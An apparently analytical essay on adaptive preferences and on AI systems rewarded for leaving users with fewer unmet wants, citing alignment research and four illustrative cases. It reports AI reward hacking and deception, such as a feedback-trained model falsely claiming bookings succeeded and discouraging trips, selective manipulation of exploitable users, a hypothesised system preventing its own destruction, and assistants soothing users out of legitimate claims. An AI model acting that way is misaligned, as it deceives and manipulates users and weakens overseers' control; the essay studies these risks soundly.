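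Other philosophers doubt that adaptation is the problem. Everybody adjusts their wants to what is feasible, and few people mourn careers ruled out by their height or lack of musical ability. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and he uses the agent's own appraisal of her preferences to separate the good from the bad. A prisoner would pass this test if she thought over how she came to prefer the library and was glad of it. Unfortunately, someone might also pass if her upbringing had shaped both her preferences and the standards she uses to appraise them.

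Dale Dorsey goes further, calling adaptive preferences "a red herring" in the title of a 2017 article. On his view, a preference counts towards someone's good if it meets the general tests for doing so, whether or not it is an adaptation. Eftekhari replies in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* that some adaptations contain a distinctive error, because people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. For example, a man who wanted a post abroad because it would be "interesting" is turned down, and then decides that his old job is more interesting. If by "interesting" he now means that he knows all his colleagues, he has changed the word's meaning without noticing. That is a reason to distrust his new preference, though he may still be happy in his old job.

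Richard Arneson's "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006) raises another problem for the desire theory. He begins with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for Catherine outlives her and wrecks his life. Almost any other desire would have brought him more satisfaction. If the theory is right, parents and teachers, who help form a child's desires while she still has few to satisfy, have a reason to encourage whichever ones are easiest to meet. Most parents do steer a child away from hopeless ambitions, but they also want her to care about things that are worth the trouble, and would feel they had failed if she cared only for things she was sure to get. The desire theory has difficulty explaining that second wish except as a means to more satisfaction later.

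### People who let go of goals

Psychologists have studied what happens to people who give up goals they can't reach. This research began largely with *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), in which Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues separated two tendencies that earlier theories had combined. *Goal disengagement* is letting go of a goal that has become unattainable, and *goal reengagement* is taking up another one. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask people how easily they usually do each, first surveying 115 undergraduates, then 120 younger and older adults, and then 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. They linked both tendencies to higher subjective well-being.

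The largest synthesis so far, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025), pools 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. It reports them as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| Outcome | Giving up unattainable goals | Taking up new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, such as depression, anxiety and stress | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Well-being, such as life satisfaction and purpose | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |
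| Impaired physical or social functioning | 0.16 | −0.15 (not significant) |

People who let go of blocked goals more easily report somewhat less distress, but no more satisfaction or purpose. People who find new goals report both less distress and more well-being. *Goal adjustment capacities and health*, an earlier meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath, also found that letting go was less strongly linked to well-being (0.08) than taking up new goals (0.19).

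None of these effects is large. A correlation of −0.12 means differences in how readily people let go account for about 1.4% of the variation in distress, and a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 6.5% of the variation in well-being. Results also varied greatly between studies. Riddell and colleagues found signs of publication bias in several of the associations, including those with distress, and rated the overall evidence as low to moderate.

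The pattern resembles the rule that subtracts frustrations from satisfactions. Dropping three blocked wants only removes three minuses from the prisoner's score, while replacing them with three wants that are then met brings it to 5. Riddell and colleagues cite evidence that taking up a new goal helps most when the person makes progress with it. The results don't prove the rule, because the questionnaires measure how people feel, and someone who rejected the desire theory could explain the results just as well by saying that people feel bad when they fail and good when they have something to do.

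The direction of causation is also unclear. About 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, and among those the link between letting go and lower distress was still −0.12, while the link between new goals and well-being was 0.29. Scientific American reports a multi-year study in which people who were bad at letting go became more depressed, eventually enough to need clinical evaluation. But the influence also ran the other way in Haase and colleagues' (2021) studies, where people with higher well-being later became better at taking up new goals, though not at letting old ones go. So some of the 0.26 link probably reflects happier people finding it easier to take up new goals.

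The association with impaired functioning is harder to interpret. Giving up goals may leave people without a purpose, or illness may force people to give up more goals. Riddell and colleagues urge caution because the association didn't appear in the longitudinal and experimental studies.

Giving up a goal seems least likely to help when nothing replaces it. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* describes a strong tendency to give up goals, combined with a weak tendency to take up new ones, as characteristic of depressed people. The paper also cites a study of older adults who had attempted suicide, in which those who gave up goals easily were more likely to harm themselves again if they also had trouble finding new ones. Among younger adults, the relationship was reversed. *Goal adjustment and well-being after an acquired brain injury* reports that patients who took up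 new goals had a better quality of life and were more satisfied, after allowing for personality and the severity of the injury, while those who gave up goals more readily were less satisfied with their lives.

Having an alternative also makes it easier to give up a blocked goal. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment in which optimistic people with a strong sense of mastery gave up on unsolvable anagrams sooner if another task was available. People with the fewest options, to whom ascetic traditions seem to offer the most, may therefore find it hardest to benefit from letting go.

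### What can a distress score show?

These studies measure something slightly different from the loss of a desire. "Letting go" on the questionnaires covers both reducing one's effort and ceasing to feel committed, and a person can do either without the other. Several theorists think that doing only one is bad for people. Someone who stops trying but stays attached to the goal is like the prisoner who no longer tests the gate but thinks about it all day. If these theorists are right, the average for "disengagement" may understate the relief of losing the desire itself, though we can't tell by how much from a questionnaire about general tendencies.

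How far lower distress counts as greater welfare depends on the theory of welfare. If a life goes well by being pleasant, distress is bad in itself and the scores measure part of what matters. Desire theorists also give the scores some weight, since nearly everybody wants not to be miserable, but they add that people can have unmet wants they don't know about. The gardener, for example, may be cheerful all winter without knowing that his tulips are dead. On Sen and Nussbaum's view, someone can have a low score and still be malnourished and underpaid, and the widows near Calcutta show how little some people report.

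The scores also don't measure whether a goal was really out of reach. A woman who gives up on a promotion because she believes her employer never promotes women may sleep better. Her relief would look the same on a questionnaire whether she was wrong about the employer or right and able to sue.

The more basic limitation is that the studies compare people who let go of goals more easily with people who let go less easily. The figure of −0.12 therefore bears on whether the prisoner would do better to stop longing for the yard. To find out whether losing the desire is as good as getting into the yard, one would have to compare people who gave up a goal with people who achieved it.

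Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues came closer to that question in "Happily Hopeless" (2009), which followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Over the next six months, patients whose colostomy was permanent became more satisfied with their lives, while those who might have theirs reversed did not. The patients who could still hope for a reversal reported doing worse, though presumably almost all of the others would have changed places with them.

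## What happens when an AI is rewarded for leaving users with fewer unmet wants?

Suppose a hospital gave its colostomy patients an AI assistant and rewarded it according to how satisfied they said they were. In the study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, the patients who became more satisfied were those whose colostomy was permanent. So the assistant might raise its score by convincing patients with a reversible colostomy that theirs was permanent too. If that worked, the assistant could learn to do it without anyone intending it, because developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

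An AI rewarded for leaving users with fewer unmet wants can either meet those wants or change them, and its score may look the same either way. This problem arises whenever people's preferences are influenceable, meaning that the system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

### Ten wants and two policies

A user has ten wants, and her assistant can meet six of them. Its developer can choose between two policies, or rules for how the system acts. Under the helping policy, the assistant spends a month finding ways to meet two more wants, so eight of the ten are met. Under the persuading policy, it spends the month talking her out of the four unmet wants, so all six of her remaining wants are met. As before, an option counts as open whether or not she still wants it.

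| How the developer scores the result | Helping | Persuading | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of her final wants that are met | 80% | 100% | Persuading |
| Final wants left unmet (fewer is better) | 2 | 0 | Persuading |
| Final wants met minus final wants unmet | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Share of her initial wants that are met | 80% | 60% | Helping |
| Options open, out of the original ten | 8 | 6 | Helping |

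The assistant doesn't need to remove all four wants to do better on the first measure. If it talks her out of three, six of her remaining seven wants are met, or 86%, which beats 80%. If it could meet all ten, both policies would score 100%, so the developer would get whichever was easier for the system to learn, and talking someone out of a trip is often easier than arranging it.

A third policy meets two more of her wants and then talks her out of the last two. It scores the same as helping alone when measured by her initial wants or her open options. These measures remove the reward for persuading her without penalizing it, so a system scored in either way could still change what she wants as a side effect, or because something else in its training encouraged it to.

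### Which of the user's preferences should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier formal work to build a general model of preferences that an AI system can change. They begin with the standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. They replace the fixed function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can then get a different score under each θ, so somebody has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

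They compare eight ways of deciding. Three of them differ only in which θ they use to score each step t before adding up the scores:

- Initial reward: the sum of R_θ₀(step t), which uses the preferences the person started with.
- Final reward: the sum of R_θ_H(step t), which uses the preferences the person ends up with.
- Real-time reward: the sum of R_θₜ(step t), which uses the preferences the person has at that step.

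Real-time reward can favour changing what a person wants, even though it sounds fair because the person living through each moment gets to judge it. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who hates them. The system loses 100 points the first time, but this also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so it gains 100 points each time after that. From the third step on, its total is higher than if it had left him alone.

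Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough period making the change always earns more real-time reward. Suppose the user with ten wants resents being talked out of four of them, so she is 40% satisfied for ten weeks and 100% satisfied afterwards. Helping would have kept her at 80% throughout. The persuading policy falls behind by 0.4 a week for ten weeks, then catches up by 0.2 a week, so the two policies are level 30 weeks after the start. A developer would therefore get the helping policy if the system were scored over 20 weeks, but the persuading policy if it were scored over a year.

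Making an AI look less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that considers only the next click will always show clickbait, even if this makes users stop trusting its recommendations.

Initial reward, which scores the system by the user's starting preferences, also has problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has an incentive to keep him one, and to pull him back if he changes his mind. Initial reward can also lead the system to move people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

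Their most cautious proposal is to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to *every* reward function the person could come to have, and then to pick one that no other policy improves on. This works well in the example of the ten wants. Helping is better than inaction by the user's original wants, 8 to 6, and equal to it by the six wants she would have after persuasion. Persuading is no better than inaction by either standard. But in Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because his two possible selves disagree about everything the system might do.

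### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this proposal would too often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that developers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy to compare it with. They define the divergence at time t as

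Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E_π[θₜ] is the preference state we would expect the person to have at time t under π, and d measures the distance between two such states. They allow a policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

The person's expected preferences must always stay within δ_max of what they would have been under the baseline, and the sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B.

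Suppose we measure distance by the number of wants the user has lost, compared with a baseline in which she keeps all ten. If the assistant talks her out of one want a week for four weeks, the distance rises from 1 to 4 and stays there. With δ_max set at 3, the policy breaks the rule in the fourth week. If the only limit is a B of 20 on the running total, it breaks the rule in the seventh week, when the total reaches 22.

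Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person has moved from the baseline, however slowly. A limit on speed would have to cap how much that distance grows from one step to the next. A lasting change also adds to the budget's running total at every step, so someone whom an assistant introduced to music, and who loved it for the rest of his life, would eventually exceed any fixed budget.

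The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which the paper leaves open. For a teaching system, it suggests a comparison with a human tutor. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention suits preventing manipulation, but not cases where a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Nussbaum's brick-carrier, Jayamma, had apparently come to accept that only men were promoted. Under that baseline, a system that encouraged her to want promotion would use up some of its budget, while one that left her resigned would use none.

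A distance can't show how a preference changed, either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but might ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise argues that satisfying a preference the system induced does not amount to flourishing. It associates flourishing with commitments that people hold on reflection and can still revise.

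Kanwal and Tran add other constraints that address some of these problems. One forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences, which would stop the hospital assistant from lying about the colostomy. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would endorse what happened. But a user whom the assistant had talked out of four wants would probably endorse it, since she would judge by the preferences the assistant had left her with.

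### Do trained systems change what people want?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences gradually shift to suit the content they expect to see, rather like the fox in the fable. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-term engagement. They trained a third to maximize long-term engagement but also rewarded it for showing content that matched the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

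| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with the added rewards | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create and worst when judged by users' initial preferences. The added rewards largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable so that shifting preferences would be rewarded. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can learn this strategy through training, but not how often the strategy would be rewarded on a real platform.

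Engagement can also rise without any change in what people want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose interests stay fixed but who linger over tempting content once they start on it. They can teach the algorithm what they really want by refusing the tempting items, but this is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Short-sighted users end up serving the algorithm's goal. In the model, adding a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm. On a real platform, someone who saw only the viewing times might wrongly conclude that these users' preferences had changed.

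In the experiment closest to removing a blocked desire, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

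The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lying, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead. Discouraging a trip is harder to recognize as harmful than lying about a ticket, so the filter missed it. In a separate task, where the model acted as a therapist, it learned to behave badly only towards users who would reward it for this, even when they were only 2% of the total. When the researchers had this model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the behaviour as being for the user's own good.

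The simulated travellers were language models, so there was no real want for the model to remove. Even a real traveller who dropped the booking might still wish she could go. But the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to discourage a request it can't fulfil, which is the first half of the persuading policy.

Real users sometimes approve of responses that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. A model tested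 as a stand-in for human preferences didn't reliably discourage such responses either. These findings suggest that the incentive exists outside simulations, though they don't show that any user stopped wanting something.

The evidence is better on how far a chatbot can change people's minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate compatible with no effect. On a broader scale of attitudes, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved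 support by 21 points and attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Its arguments were brief, and participants who were likely to hear more of them were no more persuaded. Even so, people in this group were more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

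An opinion about a policy is not a want for oneself, so the trial doesn't show how easily a chatbot could talk someone out of a trip or a career. Such wants might be harder to change, because people usually know and care more about their own lives than about basic income. But the chatbot would have far more opportunities to change them. People rarely bring up basic income, whereas someone who asks an assistant to book a trip has already raised the subject, and the assistant can question the plan openly. The figure for one open conversation may therefore be the more relevant of the two, although the researchers measured it immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The shift in attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

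The trial also differs from the mechanism in that the researchers instructed their chatbot to persuade people, while a system trained on satisfaction would have to learn without instruction that persuasion increases its reward.

### Rewarding a system for the options it leaves open

Another approach, which researchers call an empowerment objective, ignores what the user wants and rewards the system for what she can do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives the usual definition of empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and future states of the world. This measures how much knowing her actions would help us predict what will happen. The original version uses the highest possible value across all the ways she might choose her actions. For a prisoner with four open doors leading to different rooms, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the warden locks one door, it falls to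 log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, even if she never used that door.

This measure is very close to Berlin's corrected definition of freedom. A person's score doesn't rise when she gives up a blocked want, so nobody can raise it by talking her out of one.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the idea to train a coding assistant. They used a language model to find predictable stretches of code in programs that people had written. They then trained the assistant to write those stretches and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

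This method depends on what programmers are likely to do, not on everything they could do, so it again depends on their preferences. If we calculated the prisoner's score from her actual behaviour, and she always went to the library, it would be zero, because we could already predict her choice. Somebody could raise it to 2 bits by making her equally fond of all four rooms, without opening a door. This hardly matters for routine code, but it would matter for an assistant that took over people's predictable choices in general.

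Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by considering every goal a person *might* have. Their system forms no beliefs about what she actually wants. If C(g) is her chance of achieving goal g, reduced for delay, her power is

log₂ of the sum of C(g)² over all possible goals g.

Squaring gives more weight to goals she can rely on. Two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0. If the ten wants were the only possible goals, and each was either certain or out of reach, helping would score log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and persuading log₂ 6, or about 2.58. Unlike a simple count, the measure can fall when a system offers too many options, because people make more mistakes when choosing from long menus.

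Counting options is difficult here, as it was for the freedom rankings. Suppose Bob, the would-be doctor, can choose between medicine and farming. Banning medicine reduces his power from 1 bit to 0. But if the system's model lists dairy, pig and sheep farming as separate goals, he starts with 2 bits and the ban reduces his power by only about 0.42. The results differ only because the second model divides farming more finely. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead a system into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

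They also expect some awkward behaviour. The system would often prevent people from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people achieve more goals. They derived the first prediction from a simple theoretical model, but the second is only a hypothesis, and they haven't yet tested such a system on people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an assistant that empowers its own user can also leave bystanders with less control. In the library with one copy of the book, an assistant that always reserved it for Fred would empower him but disempower Ami.

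Sharma and colleagues use "empowerment" in a sense closer to Epictetus's view. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she sees it accurately and acts from her own values. This standard covers some harms that counting options misses. If an assistant met two more of the user's wants and then pressured her into giving up the last two, she would have as many options as under the helping policy, but her new judgement of what mattered might not be her own. But the standard doesn't count a locked door as a loss to someone who understands that it is locked.

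A system that ignored what its user wanted would often be a poor assistant, since it would give as much weight to keeping unwanted options open as to the one she had asked for. Heitzig and Potham therefore mention a compromise, in which the system learns what she wants and weights each goal by how likely she is to want it. But this again rewards the system for persuading her to want less. If the ten wants have equal weight, the weighted total is 0.6 at the start and 0.8 after the assistant helps her. If it instead talks her out of the four unmet wants and then updates its beliefs about her, all the weight falls on the six it can meet, and the total rises to 1.

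## When does an AI serve a user by lessening what the user wants?

A smoker who asks an AI assistant to help her lose her craving for cigarettes has chosen that change herself. If it works, the assistant has done what she wanted. It is harder to judge an assistant that weakens a want nobody asked it to weaken, as in these four cases:

- A dancer with a ruined knee asks a chatbot for exercises that will get her back on stage. Over several weeks it helps her accept that her career is over.
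- A man who has just moved to a new city spends his evenings with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. After some months he no longer much wants to meet people.
- A warehouse worker asks her employer's assistant about overtime pay that the company owes her. It sympathizes, mentions how hard the busy season is for everyone, and she drops the matter.
- A woman asks an assistant to translate her grandmother's letters, which are in a dialect it handles badly. It tells her that letters like these never translate well, and she settles for a summary.

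Each of them ends up with fewer unmet wants, so an assistant rewarded for reducing unmet wants would score well every time. Five questions help tell the cases apart.

| | The dancer | The newcomer | The worker | The letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the door really closed? | Yes, if her doctors are right | No, though making friends may be hard | No, she could still claim | Only through this assistant |
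| Who closed it? | Nobody | Nobody | The employer is holding it shut | Nobody on purpose |
| Who gains from the lost want? | Mainly the dancer | The chatbot's owner, if he pays for it | The employer | The developer, who avoids a complaint |
| Does the user know of the influence? | Perhaps | Probably not | No | No |
| Could the want return if the door opened? | Yes, if surgeons could mend her knee | It is already open, and he has stopped looking | Yes, if she learned her rights | Yes, if she met a good translator |

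If the want would return once the obstacle was gone, as the fox would want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch, the person has lost little, provided someone tells her when the option becomes available. But it isn't always a bad sign if the want wouldn't return. The dancer might come to love teaching so much that she would turn down the stage even if her knee healed, and few people would say the chatbot had wronged her.

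### The dancer

The chatbot's main risk is being wrong about the knee. Suppose that longing for a career she can't have would lower the dancer's welfare by 1 unit, and giving up a career she could have had would lower it by 9. If *p* is the probability that her career is over, encouraging her to accept that raises her expected welfare by *p* and lowers it by 9(1 − *p*), so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 0.9. A chatbot that knows only what she has typed will rarely have grounds to be that confident.

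The chatbot also won't learn from its mistakes, because a dancer who gives up too soon never finds out whether her knee would have held up on stage. She may be as grateful to the chatbot as a dancer who was right to give up.

Chatbots can relieve some kinds of distress. Researchers have mostly tested programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distressing thoughts and to do more of what they find rewarding. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more among chatbot users than in the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). Eight studies with 1,161 participants showed no significant effect on anxiety.

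*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes much the same pattern. In the earliest randomized trial it covers, college students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who only received information, but anxiety didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

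Both techniques could help the dancer. Her thought that her life is over is worth questioning, though her thought that she will never dance professionally again may be true, or may be a question for a surgeon. Doing more of what she enjoys might give her a new aim, and in the research on abandoned goals, taking up a new aim is more strongly linked to well-being than letting go of the old one.

But the trials don't measure whether people were right to give something up. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. The dancer could improve on all three after abandoning a career she might have resumed. The trials are also short. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence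 Digital Mental Health* compared two versions of Woebot among 160 adults for two weeks, with no follow-up, while a dancer might need a year to find out what her knee can do.

People who join a therapy trial also know that the program aims to change how they think and feel. The dancer asked for exercises, so the results apply less to her than to someone who sought help with grief.

### The newcomer

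In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness as how isolated people felt, regardless of how much company they had.

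By the end, participants felt slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. We would expect both changes if the chatbot had made them want less company, because they would see fewer people and mind it less. But the changes were tiny, with regression coefficients of −0.02 on scales several points long. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

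People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. If the chatbot had reduced their desire for company, we might have expected the heaviest users to feel less lonely. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

The researchers did assign the topics at random, which makes those results easier to interpret. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. So a developer who wanted to reduce loneliness might choose a different design from one who wanted to reduce dependence. Both differences faded among people who talked for longer.

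To find out whether chatbots themselves reduce socializing, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika with three weeks of a control activity. The researchers predicted that people who wanted social connection more would come to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it that way would report greater effects on their social lives. If so, the average effect could be small even if the effect on people like the newcomer was large.

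The newcomer also uses his chatbot far more than most people in Fang and colleagues' study did. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

He may not have lost his desire for company. A snack before dinner takes away a person's appetite without making her want less food in general, and an evening's chat might do the same for loneliness. If he went without the chatbot for a week and began to miss people, we would know that it had only satisfied the desire temporarily. But by then his colleagues, whose company was available to him when he moved to the city, may have stopped inviting him because he never accepted.

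### The worker

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, includes a milder version of the worker's case. A shop called Acme privately instructs its assistant to refuse refunds, which only staff in the store can approve, and to use empathetic language with customers who complain. When a customer asks whether it can give refunds, the assistant may explain that it can't and say who can, but it must not reveal the instruction about empathy.

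The customer doesn't know that the shop arranged the sympathy, but she learns where to take her complaint. The warehouse worker gets sympathy instead of being told how to claim the money. If the assistant had told her how and then sympathized about the busy season, she could still have decided that the money wasn't worth the trouble.

Suppose a user is annoyed because she believes a company owes her money. If she has misread her contract, an assistant helps her by showing her the relevant clause, even though she loses hope of being paid. If she is right, her annoyance is useful to her because it may lead her to file the claim. An assistant that can't tell whether she is right has no good reason to calm her down before finding out.

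### The letters

An assistant that is bad at something should lower people's expectations of its help. It could tell the woman that it handles this dialect poorly and that a human translator might do much better. She would then expect less from the assistant but want a translation as much as before. By blaming the letters instead, the assistant presents its own limitation as a fact about the world, and she stops looking for a translation. The model that learned to discourage trips it couldn't book behaved similarly.

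*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to "narrow". The woman now wants a summary, which the assistant can write well, and she may leave a good rating.

The developer may not gain from this in the long run. It avoids a complaint, but a user who concludes that letters can't be translated won't come back when a better model can translate them. AI models improve quickly, so that model could arrive within months. An honest answer would at least give her a reason to try again.

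### Four ways to judge the service

Whether the AI served these people depends on what counts as service. We might judge it by how satisfied the user ends up, what options she has, how free she is from another's power, or whether, on reflection, she would endorse the AI's influence.

| Did the AI serve the user? | Satisfaction | Open options | Freedom from another's power | Reflective endorsement |
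|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dancer | Yes, once the longing fades | No difference, unless she finds new ones | Yes, if she can see the influence and stop it | Probably |
| The newcomer | Yes, while he is content | No, once people stop inviting him | No, if he now depends on one company | It depends on him |
| The worker | At first, until she needs the money | No, once her claim expires | No | No |
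| The letters | A little | No difference, while she can hire a translator | No, if the developer can hide the limits that matter to her | Only if the assistant admits the limit is its own |

Someone who measures service by satisfaction needn't approve of what happened to the worker, because her overtime pay would have satisfied many other wants over her lifetime. They can also take the newcomer's own experience seriously. If he enjoys his evenings and misses nothing, it is hard to see who else is entitled to call them bad for him. For a housebound man with few visitors, the chatbot may be the best company available, and reminding him of what he lacks could be cruel.

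Counting options protects the newcomer, who may want friends again in five years. But it leaves out the dancer's relief entirely, and it gives surprisingly little reason to object in the case of the letters, because the woman can hire a translator whether or not she knows that one could help. In the same way, the prisoner could enter a workshop that she wrongly believed was locked.

People who care about freedom from another's power would object to the worker's situation even if her employer had always paid on time. The company controls her pay and writes the instructions for the assistant she complains to, so it could withhold the money and then weaken her wish for it. She would be safer with an adviser the company hadn't chosen. This view can justify safeguards before anyone suffers a loss, which is harder on the other three. But almost every assistant belongs to a company that could change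 it overnight, so defenders of this view, like the republicans who had to allow for doorkeepers, need to say how much exposure is too much.

The great strength of reflective endorsement is that it lets us judge identical conversations differently for different people. A man who has always preferred solitude might be glad that the chatbot made it easier, while another would be horrified to realize how he had spent the year. To guard against approval that the assistant has produced, we can ask whether the user would have agreed beforehand, had she known what the assistant would do and why, and whether she agrees now that she knows. The worker would say no both times, but the dancer might well have refused at the start and be grateful at the end. When the answers conflict like this, the assistant has a reason to go slowly and be open about what it is doing.

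In three of the cases, an assistant could meet all four standards reasonably well just by being honest about whether what the user wants is really blocked. It could tell the dancer what her doctors know and don't know, show the worker how to claim, and admit to the woman that it reads the dialect badly. They could then decide for themselves what to go on wanting. The newcomer's case is harder because the chatbot needn't have told him anything false. It influenced him by being pleasant company every evening, and no correction would undo that.

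### Signs of lost judgement

Sharma and colleagues checked conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of distorted judgement. They found potential for at least moderate harm of this kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. So the risk is highest on subjects like the newcomer's loneliness and the dancer's knee.

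These figures measure the *potential* for harm, and signs of actual harm were much rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, the category closest to a lost want. This is only slightly reassuring, because they had to rely on signs within the conversation, such as regret, and a person who has stopped wanting something usually doesn't regret it. The worker who dropped her claim would look like a satisfied user. They say their figures are probably lower bounds.

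The results also suggest that today's assistants more often err in the other direction. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought, including elaborate suspicions of persecution. By default, such an assistant would be more likely to inflame the worker's grievance than soothe it. So the worker's case probably requires an employer who has asked for calm, or a system that has learned that calm employees give better ratings.

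### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rule about companionship is the strictest published norm that bears on these cases. Its models may not form any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and neither users nor businesses can turn the rule off. The rule therefore protects the newcomer's desire as well as his opportunities. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user feels like giving up on his friends, and the model gently suggests telling them how he feels. He didn't ask for that influence either, but it tends to preserve his desire for friendship.

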